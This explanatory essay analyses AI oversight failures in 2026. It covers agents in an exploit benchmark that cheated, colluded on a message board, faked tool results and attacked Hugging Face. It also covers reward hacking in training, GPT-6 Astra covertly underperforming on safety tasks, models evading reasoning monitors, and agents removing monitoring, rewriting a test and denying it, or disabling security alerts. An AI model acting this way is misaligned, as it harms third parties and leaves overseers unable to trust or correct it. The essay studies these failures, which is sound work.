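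Impossible tasks did much to start this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The impossible tasks worked much like the common trigger in the example of 10,000 agents, except that these agents could also recruit each other.

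The agents mainly wanted to find out from Hugging Face how their work would be graded. They had read the public ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would check both whether they had the right flag and whether they had used the intended weakness to get it. They expected a model to make the second check by reading their transcripts. Most of them had already obtained the right flag by cheating, so they looked for a way to make it seem legitimate.

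OpenAI's own version of the grading code checked only the flag, not how an agent had reached it. The agents could have passed by submitting their flags, but some spent days on an attack that, as OpenAI notes, did not improve their scores.

If the agents had known this, they might never have attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have recorded successes on tasks that nobody can do. Such successes may have been recorded before. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks, or about 270 to 360, are impossible by the intended route, yet only 198 had never received a correct answer. Unless the estimate is too high, models had produced the correct flag for at least 70 impossible tasks.

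Expecting a check did not discourage the agents from cheating, and it gave them a reason to falsify the evidence. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record. About 7% had faked the results of some tool calls, always in small tests that were easy to spot. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found the fakes in transcripts from OpenAI, so the two reports may refer to different logs.

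### No reward for giving up

The scoring also gave agents no reason to stop. If a flag earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, an agent with probability q of getting the flag by any means has an expected score of q if it continues and 0 if it stops. Continuing therefore gives the higher expected score, however small q is.

A developer could pay s points for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If the agent believes the task is impossible with probability h, stopping is better when

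s · h > q

With s = 0.5 and h = 0.9, the agent should stop unless it estimates its chance of getting the flag at more than 45%. But if an agent already has the flag through cheating, and the scorer checks nothing else, q is 1, and no reward below 1 makes stopping the better choice. The reward for stopping therefore works only when combined with a check on how the agent got its answer, and only if the developer can tell which tasks are impossible.

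OpenAI is now extending both kinds of grading with newer graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The laboratory game in which agents reviewed each other's work had a similar gap, because agents had no verdict to give on work they couldn't check.

### How OpenAI thinks training contributed

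OpenAI went back and searched the reasoning that the research model had written out during training, known as its chains of thought. During one training run, the agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to use. Some of this probing earned a reward, which made the agents more likely to do it again.

One agent, for example, had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original and copied it, and the grader gave it a high reward because the copy worked perfectly. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp through an interface that had no way to set the time. It gained more control over its machine than it was meant to have, changed the time and received the reward. Both graders judged the result correctly but did not consider how the agent had achieved it.

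OpenAI also trains agents to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this taught them to look for collaborators even when the tool was off. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant during the training run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, so the behaviour isn't unique to this model.

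An earlier message board existed during training. OpenAI cleared it in early July, more or less by accident, when it rebuilt the service after an outage. On 8 July, agents that had trained while the old board existed set up a new one. Clearing the old board removed its messages, but training had already changed the model's weights.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits what theory predicts about training against a flawed judge. But it relies on the company's own analysis, because the METR and Redwood investigation didn't cover the training. The model was also becoming more capable during the run, so a rising trend could be due to the rewards, greater skill, or both.

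### Warnings that people saw

OpenAI's AI monitors read agents' chains of thought in many of its main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations where the attack began. OpenAI had also left out safeguards it uses with customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

People and security software did notice parts of what was happening. The table gives the main warnings from OpenAI's reports.

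| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know how serious this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after the outage led staff to a serious break-in on the internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
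| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The last alert shows monitoring working, though it came six days after the main attack on Hugging Face had ended. It came from a tool that watched accounts, not from a judge that read the agents' reasoning.

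The June alert is more troubling because responders knew, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that agents were using an internal service to leave messages and reach other parts of the network. They still advised letting the run continue. A more accurate monitor would not have helped unless someone had also drawn a different conclusion from its alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes some warnings that OpenAI missed and others that it failed to act on.

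OpenAI has since changed the rule for responders. Its monitors now alert researchers and security staff at any hour to the most severe cases, and responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. However, each false alarm can take up half an hour or halt a run.

### What would have prevented the attack

After the incident, OpenAI tested several safeguards against it. It found that the monitoring system it had by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Its Auto-review system for Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tried. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and software it uses in its products, their tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym tasks could fall by a factor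 of more than 100. In a later post on its preparations for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests after using the incident to improve its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would have caught the attack too. Agents might also have acted differently after a reviewer blocked their first attempt, which a test on old transcripts can't show.

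The records show that large numbers of agents can fail in this way, but they don't show which oversight signal would have prevented it. A scorer that rewarded stopping might have kept agents from looking for a way around their tasks. A monitor might have caught the first messages, and a person could have stopped the run in June. The record is consistent with all three possibilities, and OpenAI can't repeat the events of July with only one of these signals changed.

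If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the message board. Of the 533 agents active on it while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. These agents had already found the board and started using it, so 90% isn't the rate at which an ordinary agent would attack a company. Some agents refused, including one that saw what the others were doing and called it "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

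### AI agents reading the logs

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 130,000 hours, or 65 working years, to read them all, which would cost $6.5 million at $50 an hour. The investigators instead used GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed large groups of subagents. They spent about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

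The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow, and they missed the most important findings. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analyst's account never made clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the message board, though that approval came from other agents in the attack.

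Like the analyst, one of the attacking agents had accepted a peer's approval as if the peer had the authority to give it. According to OpenAI, the agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as the authorisation it needed.

This resembles the shared errors that judges make in experiments, but it could also be a general weakness of models that spend a long time reading another agent's reasoning. Wijk and colleagues improved the results somewhat by changing their prompts. They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They noticed no deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, but they couldn't rule it out. Using another company's model would at least have avoided having GPT-5.6 Sol investigate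 copies of itself.

However, the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. The main numbers are probably sound, because the investigators could check them in simpler ways. For example, they took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had sent each one, to test whether they had most of the relevant transcripts. Their descriptions of what agents were thinking are less certain, because they rely more on the analysts' summaries.

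The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the data, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They say OpenAI made no undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions. They were not paid, but acknowledge considering how their report might affect other companies' willingness to invite outsiders. Their report still includes much more of the agents' own reasoning than OpenAI's technical report does. The lack of such material in the technical report is a main complaint in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

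### Work left undone without a word

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did less work on some safety research than on comparable tasks, without disclosing this to the researchers. This failure is much harder to see than the July attack, which left tens of thousands of messages behind.

Researchers were the first to notice that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning solutions that worked, adding unnecessary preparations and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment in most of these sessions. One project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly after the researcher switched to another model.

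OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. In one version, the names, comments and documentation presented the work as safety research, and in the other as research on making models more capable. A hidden rubric measured how much of each task the model completed. Astra completed about 10% of the rubric items on the safety version and 16% on the capability version, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

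OpenAI then excluded sessions in which Astra showed some sign of reluctance. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, gives the gap that remained at each step.

| Sessions included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without a written decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without any written ethical doubt | 0.75 |

A monitor that searches chains of thought for a decision to withhold help would therefore miss most of the problem. Searching for any ethical doubt would catch more, but most of the sessions it flagged might be fine. In everyday use, Astra expressed such doubt in 7.9% of its chains of thought on safety work and 2.9% on capabilities work. The last row may exaggerate the role of doubt, because Astra could have expressed it mainly on the tasks where the two versions differed most.

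A judge reading one session could not have found this gap, because completing 10% of a hard task is not suspicious in itself. A developer needs about 490 independent rubric items for each version to detect a difference between 10% and 16% four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers could notice the gap sooner because they had another model to compare with Astra, which is a good practical reason to keep a second model, even one from the same company.

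The gap was near zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew to six points by the end. OpenAI found that one of the graders used in this training could score covert underperformance higher than either an open refusal or complete work. If that grader had much influence, AI feedback was training the model to hide its reluctance. OpenAI couldn't establish that the grader caused the gap, and one set of example answers is also a suspected cause.

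OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically, for instance to obstruct safety research. OpenAI's simplest explanation is excessive caution, and consistent with this, telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. Much of the affected work involved tasks such as training a model to evade monitors, which Astra may have treated as requests to refuse. Researchers could easily have dealt with an open refusal, but by only appearing to try, Astra could lead them to conclude that a method didn't work.

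### Fewer alarms can mean two things

OpenAI also ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, monitors raised about half as many serious flags as they had for GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of correct flags depends on both the model and the monitor:

correct flags = number of tasks × rate of bad behaviour × share that the monitor catches

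If monitors caught 80% of Sol's bad behaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. There is some evidence that Astra could be harder to monitor. When OpenAI told models to alter their written reasoning in particular ways, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases with reasoning of moderate length, and Sol in 16.1%. OpenAI concludes that models like Astra could evade its monitors, but the evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to try.

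Tests of a model's actions rather than its written reasoning avoid some of this problem, but their results conflict. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and may go beyond its permitted target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Britain's AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking in simulated attacks on outside parties, which Astra completed in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. Clearer limits reduced Astra's rate substantially. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, adds that Astra often recognises when someone is testing it, so its good results may partly reflect this awareness.

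Newer models still have this problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's review of the documentation for the next version, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors better than its predecessor in some tests. Both new models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. On the login program, such a model would fix the password check, as in attempt A, but not mention the test that still fails.

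### When agents can change the monitor

A monitor is software, so coding agents may have access to it. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* describes two cases that OpenAI reported from early October 2026. In one, a developer asked GPT-6 Astra to adapt some code to match a reference version. The reference version had no monitoring, so Astra removed the monitoring from the code it was adapting. It also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that required the monitor to be absent. Astra reported the job as complete without mentioning these changes, and when the developer asked whether it had removed the monitoring, it said it had not.

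This is a real case of attempt B, except that the rewritten test protected the oversight system itself. A reviewer who relied on the test results would not have noticed the problem.

In the other case, a researcher told GPT-6.1 Sol not to send any messages. Eighty-two messages later, Sol applied this instruction to automatic alerts for the security team and had them switched off, although a subagent had advised against it. The monitor kept running and saved its findings but no longer notified anyone. OpenAI doesn't know why its models do this, and the cause may just be excessive persistence with the task.

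OpenAI has responded by having Auto-review block attempts to disable monitoring. Codex is better protected because its monitor runs in the service that handles requests to the model, where the agent can't reach it. Some work in large populations can still go unmonitored. OpenAI has seen agents start other workloads without monitoring, so the monitor covered only the original agent.

Anthropic's run with 1,000 agents on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a more hopeful example. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team with general tools, a shared database and layered safety controls. The database gave the agents an authorised way to share their work, and Lean checked the proof. But a single success is weak evidence about the safety controls. As with sampled transcripts, a developer would need about 300 runs without a serious failure to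 show that fewer than 1% go seriously wrong, and some way to be sure that no failures were missed.
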